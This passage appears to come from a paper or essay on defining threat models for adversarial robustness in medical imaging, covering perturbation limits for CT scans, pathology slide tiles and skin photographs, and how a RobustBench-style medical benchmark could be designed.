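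For CT, the form can give the radius in Hounsfield units and specify that the attack perturbs the scan before windowing, so that hospitals with different windows can use the same radius.

Pathology lacks such a simple limit because the diagnosis often depends on the arrangement of many cells rather than the brightness of one spot. A blinded reader test is a better basis for the radius here. A whole slide contains far more pixels than a network can take at once, so software cuts it into tiles and combines the results. The form must specify whether the attacker may alter every tile, and the harmful error should be a wrong diagnosis for the whole slide.

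With skin photographs, the attacker may control the scene as well as the file. A clinic can change the lighting, move the camera or mark the skin before taking the picture, and the phone may then compress the image and erase faint noise. The threat model should therefore list physical changes separately under permitted changes, and a test on the stored file should include the compression.

A medical benchmark could follow RobustBench by setting a different radius for each dataset and keeping a separate leaderboard for each norm. It would also have to fix the network, data and compute, or readers could again compare only finished models, not the training methods.
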